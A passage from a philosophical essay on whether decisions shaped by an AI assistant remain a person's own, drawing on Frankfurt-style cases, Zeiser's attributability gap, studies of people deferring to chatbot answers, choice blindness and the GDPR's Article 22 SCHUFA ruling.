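Enoch thinks that people are responsible for their own actions whether or not they acknowledge it, and that nobody now can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, whatever they say, because it is too far from their agency. He uses the term "penumbral agency" for cases between these extremes, such as the actions of one's country, those of one's young children and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. People are not initially responsible for these things, but they can become responsible by taking responsibility, and they may have a moral duty to do so.

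The cancelled lease would fit among these examples, since the assistant was acting in Ana's name on a task she had given it. The letter of acceptance is different because she sent it herself. Enoch seems to disagree with Fischer and Ravizza about the letter, since he holds that she is responsible for her own actions whether or not she takes responsibility for them. The two views are easier to combine if we read Fischer and Ravizza as explaining what makes an action fully hers.

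Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, considers harm caused by AI for which nobody meets the usual conditions of control and knowledge. He assumes for the sake of argument that such responsibility gaps exist, and asks whether someone could close one simply by taking responsibility, much as a person gives permission by consenting. He thinks people can make themselves answerable this way, even after the harm, but he rejects a proposal that military commanders accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. In *AI and Responsibility*, he argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

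If Ana agrees to answer for the lease, her landlord has someone to question, but this does not change how the decision was made. A minister who takes responsibility for an official's mistake does not become the person who made the official's decision. Likewise, offering to answer for the ranking would not turn the company's weights into Ana's own priorities.

### Responsibility before control

Van de Poel and Sand suggest that people can sometimes take responsibility first and then seek the control it requires. They mean forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to see to it that something happens. In their example, a resident worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot install speed bumps, so it would be unfair for others to make her responsible for road safety. She may still take on that responsibility herself, and then organise her neighbours or run for the city council.

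In their view, a person can reasonably take on such a responsibility if she reasonably believes that she knows, or can find out, at least one workable process that would produce the result. She must also reasonably believe that she has, or can acquire, guidance control over the steps needed to monitor that process and intervene in it, and those steps must be able to affect whether the result comes about. She does not need to be able to guarantee success. The director of a bus company can fulfil his responsibility for passengers' safety by hiring qualified drivers and maintaining the vehicles, even if a storm then causes an accident.

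Suppose Ana learns of the update and resolves to make the assistant's rankings reflect her priorities. She could write down how much career and home matter to her, test the assistant every month on a few close decisions, and stop using its rankings when they no longer match. This could give her control over later decisions, but it would not make her acceptance of the post any more her own.

Van de Poel and Sand compare such commitments to promises, which are usually voluntary and can be unwise. A new responsibility may take time from existing obligations, and Ana's monthly tests would be a poor use of the weekends she owes her father. They also think taking responsibility can become a duty, depending on how serious the problem is, whether the person is unusually able to deal with it and how closely she is connected to it. Ana is closely connected to her own rankings, but the company is far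 better able to correct them.

Her resolution also has to be feasible. If the company keeps no public record of its changes and the assistant doesn't reveal its weights, she may have no good reason to believe that she can keep its rankings in line with her priorities. She could still resolve to do something smaller, such as ranking her options herself before she looks at the assistant's list.

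## An AI that could override the choice but does not

In the versions of Ana's case discussed so far, the assistant contributed something to her decision, such as a fact, a desire or a ranking, but in another version it contributes nothing. Ana's imaginary implant would have shifted her mood if she had been about to decline, but she accepts for her own reasons, so the implant only monitors her. She could not have declined, but it is hard to see how a device that never intervened could make the decision less her own.

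### Frankfurt's argument

The principle of alternate possibilities is that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have avoided it. Ordinary excuses seem to support it. If a man coughs during a lecture because an insect has flown into his mouth, he can ask the annoyed speaker what he should have done instead, and blame seems unfair if the speaker has no answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), both sides in the debate about determinism usually took the principle for granted until about 1970.

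Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. He thought the principle seemed plausible largely because of cases such as coercion, in which the same circumstances leave a person no alternative and also make him act. But circumstances can leave a person no alternative without making him act. In Frankfurt's example, a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

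The best-known version is Fischer's, from *Responsibility and Control* (1982), an article whose title he used again for his book with Ravizza. Here Black is a neurosurgeon who secretly puts a device in Jones's brain while removing a tumour. A computer monitors Jones through the device. If he shows an inclination to decide to vote for the Democrat, the computer will make him decide to vote for the Republican, and do so. Jones decides on the Republican without any help. Cova, in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, sets out the general argument in five steps, which for Jones are as follows:

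1. Jones would be responsible for his vote if there were no device in his brain.
2. The device is the only difference between that case and this one, and it never acts, so it makes no difference to his responsibility.
3. Therefore Jones is responsible for his vote with the device in place.
4. With the device in place, he could not have done otherwise.
5. Therefore a person can be responsible for something he could not have avoided, and the principle is false.

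Frankfurt supports the second step by pointing out that without Black, everything would have happened the same way and for the same reasons. Since Black's presence doesn't help explain what Jones did, Frankfurt sees no reason to give it any weight when judging Jones. He proposes a different principle, which excuses a person if he acted as he did only because he had no alternative.

Frankfurt noted that a programmed machine could take Black's place, so the argument also applies to Ana's implant. Ana accepted because she wanted the work, and her father can hold her accountable for breaking her promise. Fischer and Ravizza would say that she lacks regulative control, which requires alternatives, but may still have guidance control, which does not.

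### Flickers of freedom and the prior sign

Some defenders of the principle reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown an inclination to vote for the Democrat. A better version of this reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Naylor, is that Jones did not have to vote for the Republican by his own choice, because the computer would have made him do it if he had not chosen to. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom".

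He objects that a flicker is not robust enough to matter. If Jones had taken this alternative, the device would have produced the vote and Jones would have been its puppet. It is unclear how the possibility of something else happening to Jones could make him responsible for what he did. Some defenders answer that the alternative need not be an action, since its existence indicates that nothing determined his choice. Others hold that refraining from voting without the device's intervention is something Jones does.

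Ana has a flicker of freedom too, since she could have accepted because the implant made her, rather than on her own. That difference matters, but we can describe it by saying what actually moved her, without mentioning any alternative. And triggering the implant would not have let her stay near her father.

The other main defence of the principle is a dilemma about the sign the device relies on. To intervene in time, the computer must detect some sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as an inclination towards the Republican. If the inclination determines his decision, then a prior cause has fixed his choice, and defenders of the principle, who tend to think that determinism rules out responsibility, will not agree that he is responsible. If it does not determine his decision, then he could still have decided on the Democrat after the computer had registered the inclination and left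 him alone, and that alternative is more than a flicker.

Fischer answers the first half of the dilemma by arguing that even if Jones is not responsible, the idle device is not the reason. Pereboom answers the second half with a different sign. His character Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction and could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him, though even then he might go ahead. A device would make him cheat if it detected such a reason. None occurs to him, although nothing guaranteed this, and he cheats on his own. Mele and David Robb use no sign. Their Black starts a process in someone's brain that will produce a decision at a set moment unless the person makes the same decision on his own at that moment. Critics suspect that closing off every other outcome in the brain amounts to determining the decision.

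Pereboom's version seems more promising, but its success depends largely on whether the person can bring the thought to mind at will. Suppose Ana could decline only after picturing her father eating alone, and that picture would trigger the implant. If the picture could only have come to her on its own, she had little control over whether it did. If she could have chosen to think about him, she had a somewhat important alternative, even though the implant would have stopped her from going on to decline.

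### A device that makes mistakes

Frankfurt stipulated that Black was an excellent judge of what Jones would decide. In a footnote, he imagined that Jones's face had always twitched before one kind of decision and never before the other. A real device would have to rely on less dependable signs.

Suppose Ana makes 100 decisions and, left alone, would dissent from what the implant is set to bring about in 5 of them. The implant detects 90% of these dissents and wrongly flags 10% of the other decisions. On average, the results are:

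| | Ana would dissent | Ana would comply |
|---|---|---|
| The implant intervenes | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| The implant stays idle | 0.5 | 85.5 |

The implant intervenes 14 times, and 9.5 of those, about two-thirds, replace choices she would have made anyway. The proportion is high because she rarely dissents. If she were going to dissent only once in 100 decisions, the same implant would intervene 10.8 times, and 9.9 of those interventions would be needless.

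Frankfurt's argument gives no reason to hold Ana responsible for the 9.5 replaced choices. The outcome is the one she would have chosen, but the implant produced it. In a similar, earlier example of Frankfurt's, another Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He is so frightened that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt thinks this Jones may be responsible for the decision but can hardly be responsible for the action.

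If Ana had tried to refuse, the implant would have had a one-in-ten chance of failing to stop her, so it did not completely rule out refusal. A defender of the principle can therefore agree that she is responsible. To refute the principle, Frankfurt needs a device that never fails.

We know that the implant was idle when Ana accepted the post only because that is part of the example. Ana herself would not know this if she couldn't feel the implant working. The implant produces 14 of the 99.5 decisions that turn out the way it is set to make them, so without other evidence she would have to put the chance that it produced her acceptance at about one in seven.

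### Jillian and the hidden chip

In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Neil Levy challenges the second step of Frankfurt's argument by reversing the example. He introduces devices that would enable someone to do something she could not otherwise do. In the case that Cova discusses, Jillian sees a child drowning. She is a good swimmer but has a phobia of deep water, and without help she would panic too badly to rescue the child. She knows about the phobia but underestimates it and thinks she could reach the child. Without her knowledge, a kindly neurosurgeon has implanted a chip in her brain. If she decided to attempt the rescue, he would use it to dampen her fear, and she would succeed. She does not try, and the child drowns.

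Jillian seems responsible for the child's death, because she could have saved him and believed she could. Without the chip she would have failed however hard she tried, so she would not seem responsible for his death, though we might still blame her for not trying. The chip never acts, yet its presence alone seems to have given her an ability on which her responsibility depends. Levy argues that if an idle device can give someone such an ability, we can't assume that an idle device never takes one away. Jones may have lost such an ability when Black operated on him, in which case the second step fails.

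Levy thinks people find that step so natural because they assume that the mind and its capacities stop at the skull. Clark and Chalmers rejected that assumption in the case of Otto's notebook.

Haji and McKenna reply that Jillian does not gain the kind of ability that grounds responsibility. Clarke grants that she does, but denies that this means Jones can lose such an ability in the same way.

Cova favours a combination of the two replies. He suggests that Jillian may gain only a possibility. If she carried a potion that suppressed her phobia, she would not yet be able to save the child, but she could become able to by drinking it. In his view, the chip likewise opens up a possibility, and this changes what she omits to do, because what someone omits depends partly on what she could have done. Without the chip she omits only to try to help, whereas with it she omits to help. Voting for the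 Republican is an act, and what kind of act it is depends only on what actually happens, so a device that never intervenes does not change it.

Cova asks what kind of ability Jillian gains, if she does gain one. Some abilities matter to responsibility only in particular circumstances. The ability to save a drowning child, for example, has no bearing on whether a person is responsible for stealing a library book. Other abilities, such as the ability to respond to reasons, are always necessary for responsibility. Jillian has that ability in everyday life, and the chip would only stop her phobia from masking it for a while. Her case is therefore not an example of an idle device creating an ability that responsibility always requires.

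Cova has another answer that does not depend on any of this. Cova says we can judge directly that Jones is responsible, without first comparing him with someone who has no device, and so avoid the disputed step. Levy responds that this direct judgement may rest on the same assumption about the skull. In *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, Cova and Naar point out that people readily accept that an idle device can take away an ability, since Frankfurt's cases depend on the device taking away the ability to do otherwise. They argue that our judgements rest on a distinction between two kinds of ability, not on a view about where the mind is.

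This seems right about Jones, because Black's computer plays no part in how he thinks. Ana's implant is less clearly separate from her, since it belongs to the assistant that does much of her planning. If the implant is part of the mechanism behind her decision, we have to hold it fixed when we test whether that mechanism responds to reasons. The mechanism then fails the test badly, because she would accept even if her father had just broken his hip. If we leave the implant out, the mechanism may pass.

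There is good reason to leave the implant out on the evening she accepts, because it only monitored her, and a security guard who watches someone write a letter does not help write it. That reason would be weaker if the same implant had been regulating her mood for months. Levy's challenge is therefore more serious for a hybrid agent than for the people in Frankfurt's examples.

### Assistance on standby

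Jillian's chip is also a model for AI that helps people only when they need it. Suppose Ana panics whenever she tries to tell her father about the offer, but an assistive implant would calm her if she started the conversation. If the implant is reliable and she knows about it, her panic is a poor excuse for saying nothing, even if the implant never acts because she never starts. If she doesn't know about it and believes she would break down, her silence is easier to excuse. Jillian didn't have that excuse, because she thought she could manage the rescue.

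Standby assistance can therefore make it fair for other people to expect more of a user, and a company that exaggerates how reliable the assistance is could expose her to unfair blame. An implant that calmed Ana half the time would give her a reason to try having the conversation with her father, but she could not reasonably promise him that she would get through it.

Calming Ana also differs from making her accept the post. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* distinguishes giving someone a powerful new desire from reducing emotional biases or the temptation to act against their sincere judgement. The first may restrict the freedom of the person's true self, but the second need not. An implant that calmed Ana would help her carry out the decision she had made instead of replacing it, as an overriding implant would.

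### Whether autonomy survives

Frankfurt's argument is about responsibility, but it extends easily to some accounts of autonomy. Ana wanted her ambition to move her, and her unaided deliberation could have been sensible. If autonomy depends only on how a decision came about, an implant that did not intervene does not reduce her autonomy.

But governing oneself may also require that one's decision settle the matter. Suppose a Greek city made its own laws, and a stronger neighbour would have annulled any it disliked but happened to like them all. The citizens would still be responsible for their laws, but the city's autonomy would be incomplete. Ana's autonomy is incomplete in a similar way. She does not have full authority over whether she goes, because a refusal would have had no effect, but her acceptance is still her own and she can be responsible for it.

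In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) think that a person can be free even without this authority. Their example, much like one of John Locke's, is someone who stays in a room without knowing that it is locked. They argue that he stays freely, because he could have deliberated in exactly the same way with the door unlocked. They add that if he doesn't check the door because he wants to stay anyway, it would be peculiar for his freedom to depend on something he freely chose not to find out.

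The first argument is better than the second. Someone may freely choose not to check her lottery ticket, but the number on it still determines whether she is rich. The man in the room stays willingly and for his own reasons, but the person with the key decides whether he can leave.

### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a device of this kind for everyone. The God Machine is a computer that monitors people's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without their noticing. If someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It leaves people free to commit lesser wrongs such as petty theft.

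The philosopher John Harris considers the machine horrific, compares it to selling oneself into slavery and objects that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that no lesson is worth the torture of a child. They compare the machine to the law but grant that the machine goes further, because people can break laws, whereas they could not commit the acts the machine prevents.

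In *Moral Blindness*, Harris argues that being good means choosing not to do wrong for a reason, rather than just happening not to do it. This is a good objection to calling the machine's interventions moral improvement, and Persson and Savulescu accept that merely blocking wrong decisions is not an enhancement. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the related point that someone who can no longer act on immoral motives may still have them. But the objection does not apply to people the machine leaves alone, since they can still refrain from murder for good reasons.

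However, they may have trouble knowing that they did. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that people would seem unable to justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from grossly immoral acts. A woman who remembers no murderous plans may never have had any, or the machine may have erased them. She is in the same position as Ana with her one chance in seven, except that she doesn't know the odds.

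In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow argues that the God Machine takes away people's freedom even when it is idle. He relies on Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose benevolent master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow thinks the machine dominates people in the same way, since its techniques could control their motives much more widely.

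Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine. This would reduce the domination if the assembly could overrule the machine. But they also want the machine to stop the assembly's members from deciding to permit the killing or torture of innocent people, so nobody could overrule it on those matters. A company with standing power over its users' implants would raise a similar worry.

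Even if the God Machine is justified, the same justification does not apply to Ana's implant. Persson and Savulescu hold that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and that only preventing something worse can justify it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes their claim that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom. Nobody would be a victim in this sense if Ana stayed at home.

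### Secret, known and self-installed overrides

A secret override does not change Ana's deliberation, so Frankfurt's argument works best for secret devices. But it still gives her a false picture of her situation, and she may rush the decision because she believes she can change her mind before the contract arrives.

If Ana knows about the override, it can influence her even if it is never used. She has less reason to weigh the offer if she will end up accepting regardless of what she concludes, and she may accept at once to avoid having her mood altered. If she accepts only because she could not do otherwise, she is excused under Frankfurt's own principle. But she could still act like the man in one of his examples, who receives an irresistible threat after he has made up his mind and then acts entirely on his original reasons. Knowing about the implant also allows her to object to it or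 have it removed, so the knowledge can give her more control over her life even when it is worse for this decision.

Ana might also install the override herself. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. In a Ulysses contract, someone similarly binds her later self. A psychiatric patient might authorise in advance treatment that she expects to refuse during a relapse. Radoilska (2012), in *Autonomy and Ulysses Arrangements*, uses such psychiatric arrangements to answer objections to a general account of autonomy. Sparrow accepts that people may sometimes increase their autonomy by modifying their own motives. At worst, he thinks, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, which people have a right to do within limits.

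Suppose Ana turned down her last offer out of guilt, regretted it for a year and had the implant set to stop her from doing so again. The implant would then be enforcing her own policy, as the ropes did for Ulysses. But Ulysses knew what he would want when he heard the song and why he should not have it. Ana's implant would react to any refusal she was about to make, even one she based on learning that her father was going blind. She had not considered that reason when she had the implant set, so it is hard to see why her earlier decision should override a refusal based on it.

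She could try to limit the contract to refusals that come from guilt. The implant would then have to distinguish guilt alone from a good reason that also makes her feel guilty, and it would probably make many mistakes. A safer contract would have the implant delay any refusal for a week. Guilt might fade in that time, but a good reason, such as her father going blind, would remain.

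## Whether approving an AI's proposal makes the decision one's own

In the simplest version of Ana's case, she approves a letter her assistant drafted, though she could have deleted it. She has no implant, and nobody has secretly changed anything. The decision seems to be hers, since nothing went out until she agreed. But the assistant had already weighed her career against her father, and her approval may have added very little.

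### The attributability gap

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that someone can make the final decision without really being its author. His concern is attributability, or whether a decision expresses the values of the person who makes it, as lenient sentences express the values of a lenient judge. An attributability gap opens when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence a decision and that the user has not endorsed as her own.

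His example is Susan, a recruiter with many applicants and one job to fill. Working alone, she would look for gender balance and diversity but sometimes put team spirit or specialist skills first, and she would be wary of workaholics. She is short of time, so she uses a program that ranks the applicants. She understands the program fairly well but can't see exactly how it weighs experience against education, or how it treats a declared commitment to diversity. If she follows its suggestion without grasping which qualities were decisive, the result reflects value judgements she never made. The program could have every fact about the applicants right and still rank them by standards that she would reject.

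Zeiser does not think a decision becomes a person's own just because her standards happen to match the program's. Suppose Ana's assistant gives career and home equal weight, as she would, but she approves its ranking without knowing this. If the company had changed the weights overnight, she would have approved the new ranking just as readily. The match makes her happy with the result, but it played no part in her approval.

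One of Zeiser's sources seems to support the opposite conclusion. He compares his view to Zheng's point that if someone would endorse her implicit bias on learning of it, we can clearly attribute the biased behaviour to her. By that test, a lucky match between the assistant's weights and Ana's should be enough to attribute the decision to her, since she would endorse the weights if she saw them. But an implicit bias is already one of the person's own dispositions, whereas the weights belong to a company's product and may stop matching Ana's at any time. Anyone who counts the assistant as part of Ana's mind will find this reply harder to give.

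### Recommendations and information

Susan's program and Ana's assistant are prescriptive systems in Zeiser's terms, because they recommend an action. A recommendation presupposes an aim, suitable means and a way of weighing drawbacks. A descriptive system supplies only information, for example that a mole may be cancerous, and someone still has to decide whether to remove the mole, watch it or leave it alone.

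Zeiser considers three remedies for the gap. Users could learn the values behind a tool and endorse them, adjust the tool to fit their own values, or take only information from it and make the value judgements themselves.

People can endorse only values they can identify. Zeiser discusses a program for breast cancer that predicts which treatment other clinicians would choose, so doctors can read its probabilities as recommendations. Because the program imitates past decisions, a doctor may not be able to tell what makes a treatment good by the program's standards. Explanations of AI outputs help only partly, since they may show which facts mattered but not why those facts should matter.

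Adjusting a tool works best for people who already know what they value. Suppose Ana could set the weights herself. With the scores from the overnight update example, the post abroad ranks first whenever career has a weight above about 0.56. If Ana feels that career counts for somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, whichever number she happens to enter will be more precise than her values, yet it will determine where she lives for three years.

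Zeiser has doubts about relying on information alone, because designers also make value judgements when they decide what to measure, which data to collect and what counts as fair. Suppose the assistant recommends nothing and only reports that living abroad would cost Ana €300 less a month. The figure leaves out two visits a month to her father at €180 each, which would make the new city €60 a month more expensive. Leaving them out is a value judgement, and Ana adopts it if she treats the figure as a plain fact. She can still correct such a figure more easily than a ranking, because she only has to ask what it includes.

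### Signing what other people drafted

People approved other people's proposals long before AI existed. Ministers sign letters that civil servants wrote, and company directors sign contracts they could not have drafted. If those decisions belong to the people who sign, it seems unfair to say that Ana's decision is not her own.

In many of these cases, however, the drafting comes after the decision, as when a director who has agreed a price asks a lawyer to put it into words. If Ana had decided to go and then asked the assistant for a letter, there would be little doubt that the decision was hers. The ranking raises doubt because it came before she had decided.

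A signature is also better evidence of accountability than of attributability. A minister who signs two hundred letters in an afternoon has to answer for all of them, but they are poor evidence of her character. Zeiser makes a similar point about managers who take the blame for their employees' decisions. Ana's signature therefore gives her father reason to hold her accountable for the letter, but little reason to think it expresses her values.

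Advisers who weigh considerations for their clients are more like Ana's assistant. Someone may follow a careers adviser without knowing how the adviser balances salary against family. Zeiser accepts that people can't avoid relying on the judgements of others, such as scientists and witnesses. He suggests that machine learning may raise extra problems because its designers make many value judgements by intuition. But careers advisers rely on intuition too, so it would be more consistent to say that a client who defers completely to her adviser also has an attributability gap. Zeiser can accept this, since he thinks that attributability may come in degrees and that a gap matters more for some decisions than for others. A gap matters less in the choice of a pension fund, for example, because few people need that choice to express who they are.

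### Four parts of approval

When someone approves a proposal, she may be doing any of four things:

- choosing it from among several options
- exercising a power to refuse that she is ready to use
- assessing the grounds for it
- endorsing the values behind it

A person doesn't need several options for her approval of an AI's proposal to make the decision her own. Someone with a single job offer can accept it wholeheartedly, and few people who accept a marriage proposal compare it with others.

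As the implant case showed, the decision may be Ana's own even if she cannot refuse. But she does need to be ready to refuse, meaning that she would have tried to if she had found something she objected to. Without that readiness, her approval only delays the letter. The ability to refuse still matters, because without it she cannot stop a proposal she objects to.

Assessing the grounds and endorsing the values can substitute for each other. Suppose Ana thinks about what her promise to her father is worth and concludes that she should go. She doesn't need to know the assistant's weights, because she has settled the matter by her own weighing. Or suppose she is too busy to weigh this offer, but she checked the weights last month and accepted them as hers. The assistant's ranking is then based on her values. If she has done neither, she has consented to the proposal without making the value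 judgement it depends on.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people care about an adviser's reasons as well as its conclusions. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued kindness above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because going would show care for the friend. Another recommended the party because going would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, saying that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

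In 40% of choices, participants picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. People therefore don't simply want an AI to agree with them. But the study gives little sign that they object to an AI agreeing with them for the wrong reasons, because when two advisers both recommended the option that a participant's values favoured, the advisers' reasons made no detectable difference. The study measured only which adviser people would ask, not whether they would regard the resulting decision as their own.

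Participants turned down all three advisers more often when they were asked to give up more control. They did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about letting one draft a message for review, and 38% of choices about letting one act for them. The 27% figure is less comparable because the drafting tasks involved different situations from the others. Many people apparently see a difference between approving a draft and handing over the action, even though they may approve the draft after barely reading it.

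### When the assistant also sets the options

Suppose the assistant shows Ana three jobs and, after carefully weighing the reasons, she picks the post abroad. She could have refused. But the assistant left out a fourth option, asking the institute for a one-year contract with regular months at home. Her preference among the three jobs is her own, but she never had the chance to consider the arrangement that might have suited her best, and she couldn't have known from the screen that it was missing.

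People may not feel less responsible for a decision when an AI rules out most of their options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, of which an AI system left six, four, two or one available. Participants with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. Those with two, four or six did not differ significantly, even though the AI had ruled out four of the six actions for those left with two.

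The AI in this experiment removed only unsuitable actions, so participants lost nothing of value. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to limit choices without reducing the sense of responsibility, but they warn against pseudo-choices, in which the alternatives are useless. An assistant that listed the post abroad beside two terrible jobs would give Ana such a choice. She might feel fully responsible for picking the only sensible option on a list that someone else had drawn up. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Rejecting the whole list would be more useful to Ana, who still has a job and can look for other arrangements.

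Outside observers seem to hold a person less responsible for a decision when the person contributed less to it. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 people to read about a legal decision that had turned out badly. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 when the AI had only organised documents. The rating fell to 4.44 when the AI had made a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect and revise, and to 3.87 when the reviewer had mainly checked for procedural errors before confirming. Ratings of whether the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement fell similarly, from 5.66 to 3.88.

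The stories differed in what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily she could intervene, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these features. The ratings of ownership also partly repeat information given in the stories. Still, readers gave the reviewer who merely confirmed the recommendation a good deal of responsibility, much as people do with a minister who signs a document without reading it.

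### How often people approve wrong answers

Ana might say that she was ready to refuse but had no reason to. To test whether people are ready to refuse, researchers have to give them proposals they ought to reject. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans and predictions beforehand.

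Participants answered seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants with access to the chatbot, ChatGPT running GPT-4o, could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

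In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when set to be wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit had little effect on how often people followed wrong answers.

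The figure of 79.8% overstates how much the chatbot changed, because its wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make anyway. These answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points over all puzzles, including those on which people didn't consult the chatbot. If they had no effect on those puzzles, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the rest. So people adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they received, and about 27 of those 80 replaced an answer they would have got right. Most of the others were cases of accidental agreement, in which the participant would have made the same mistake unaided.

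In the third experiment, money and feedback made people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. When they requested an answer that turned out to be wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often.

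We learn little about someone's judgement from her approval if she would have approved either way, so it is useful to compare how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Without monetary rewards or feedback, participants followed 87.6% of the right answers and 80.0% of the wrong ones, a difference of less than 8 points. With both, the difference was more than 34 points, though they still followed most of the wrong answers. Because participants received the money and feedback together, we can't tell which did more.

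Shaw and Nave call uncritical adoption of this kind "cognitive surrender", and they distinguish it from using a tool as part of one's own reasoning. They accept that deferring to a system that is usually right can be sensible, and they acknowledge that they tested only one kind of puzzle, in a single session. People may be more careful when deciding whether to move abroad than when solving a puzzle about the price of a ball. But the remedy that worked in the experiment is less available to Ana, because nobody can tell her right after she sends the letter that she gave her father too little weight. If she finds out a year later, she may not connect the mistake with the ranking.

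### Defending choices they did not make

Zeiser hopes that answerability can help here. He thinks that if someone can explain and justify a decision by her own values, it is guaranteed to be attributable to her. Experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on that guarantee.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

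In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found the same effect with moral opinions. They asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with a series of statements, and a hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two of them. When participants read the statements aloud and explained their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements. Many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had marked.

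Neither experiment involved AI, and both concerned choices with little at stake. Ana would surely notice if the assistant sent a refusal instead of an acceptance, but she might not notice that its letter attributed her interest to the field station when she had cared more about the hydrology. She might later give her father the same reason and believe it. Being able to justify the decision therefore doesn't show that she made it for those reasons. Zeiser could reply that answerability requires her to give the reasons that actually moved her. That would restore the guarantee, but neither Ana nor her father could tell from a fluent answer whether she had done so.

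She would have better evidence if she had written down her reasons before seeing the ranking. She could then compare them with the letter, much as the experimenters compared the photograph a participant was holding with the one the participant had first pointed to.

### When a signature counts in law

European law has to distinguish real human decisions from nominal ones. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a person's approval were always enough to make a decision human, companies could avoid the rule by having an employee approve automated decisions without reviewing them.

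Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it treated the weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in her protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score if it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Ana's father would have much the same difficulty if he asked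 why the post ranked first, because Ana sent the letter without knowing the weights, and the company that knows them did not send it.

The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument. The National Law Review reports that it held that calculating a score is itself automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly on" the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Clark and Grentzenberg (2023) explain that the Court interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the score's determining role. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* adds that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and concludes that it made no difference whether people at the bank were involved. But the ruling is mainly about the score's status and does not specify what a reviewer would have to do for her review to count.

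Lawyers and national authorities have had to work out when a score plays the determining role in a decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* warns companies against using a score as a knock-out criterion. To avoid giving the score the determining role, they would have to show that it plays only a supporting part in an overall assessment. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, finds a principle against rubber-stamping in national case law.

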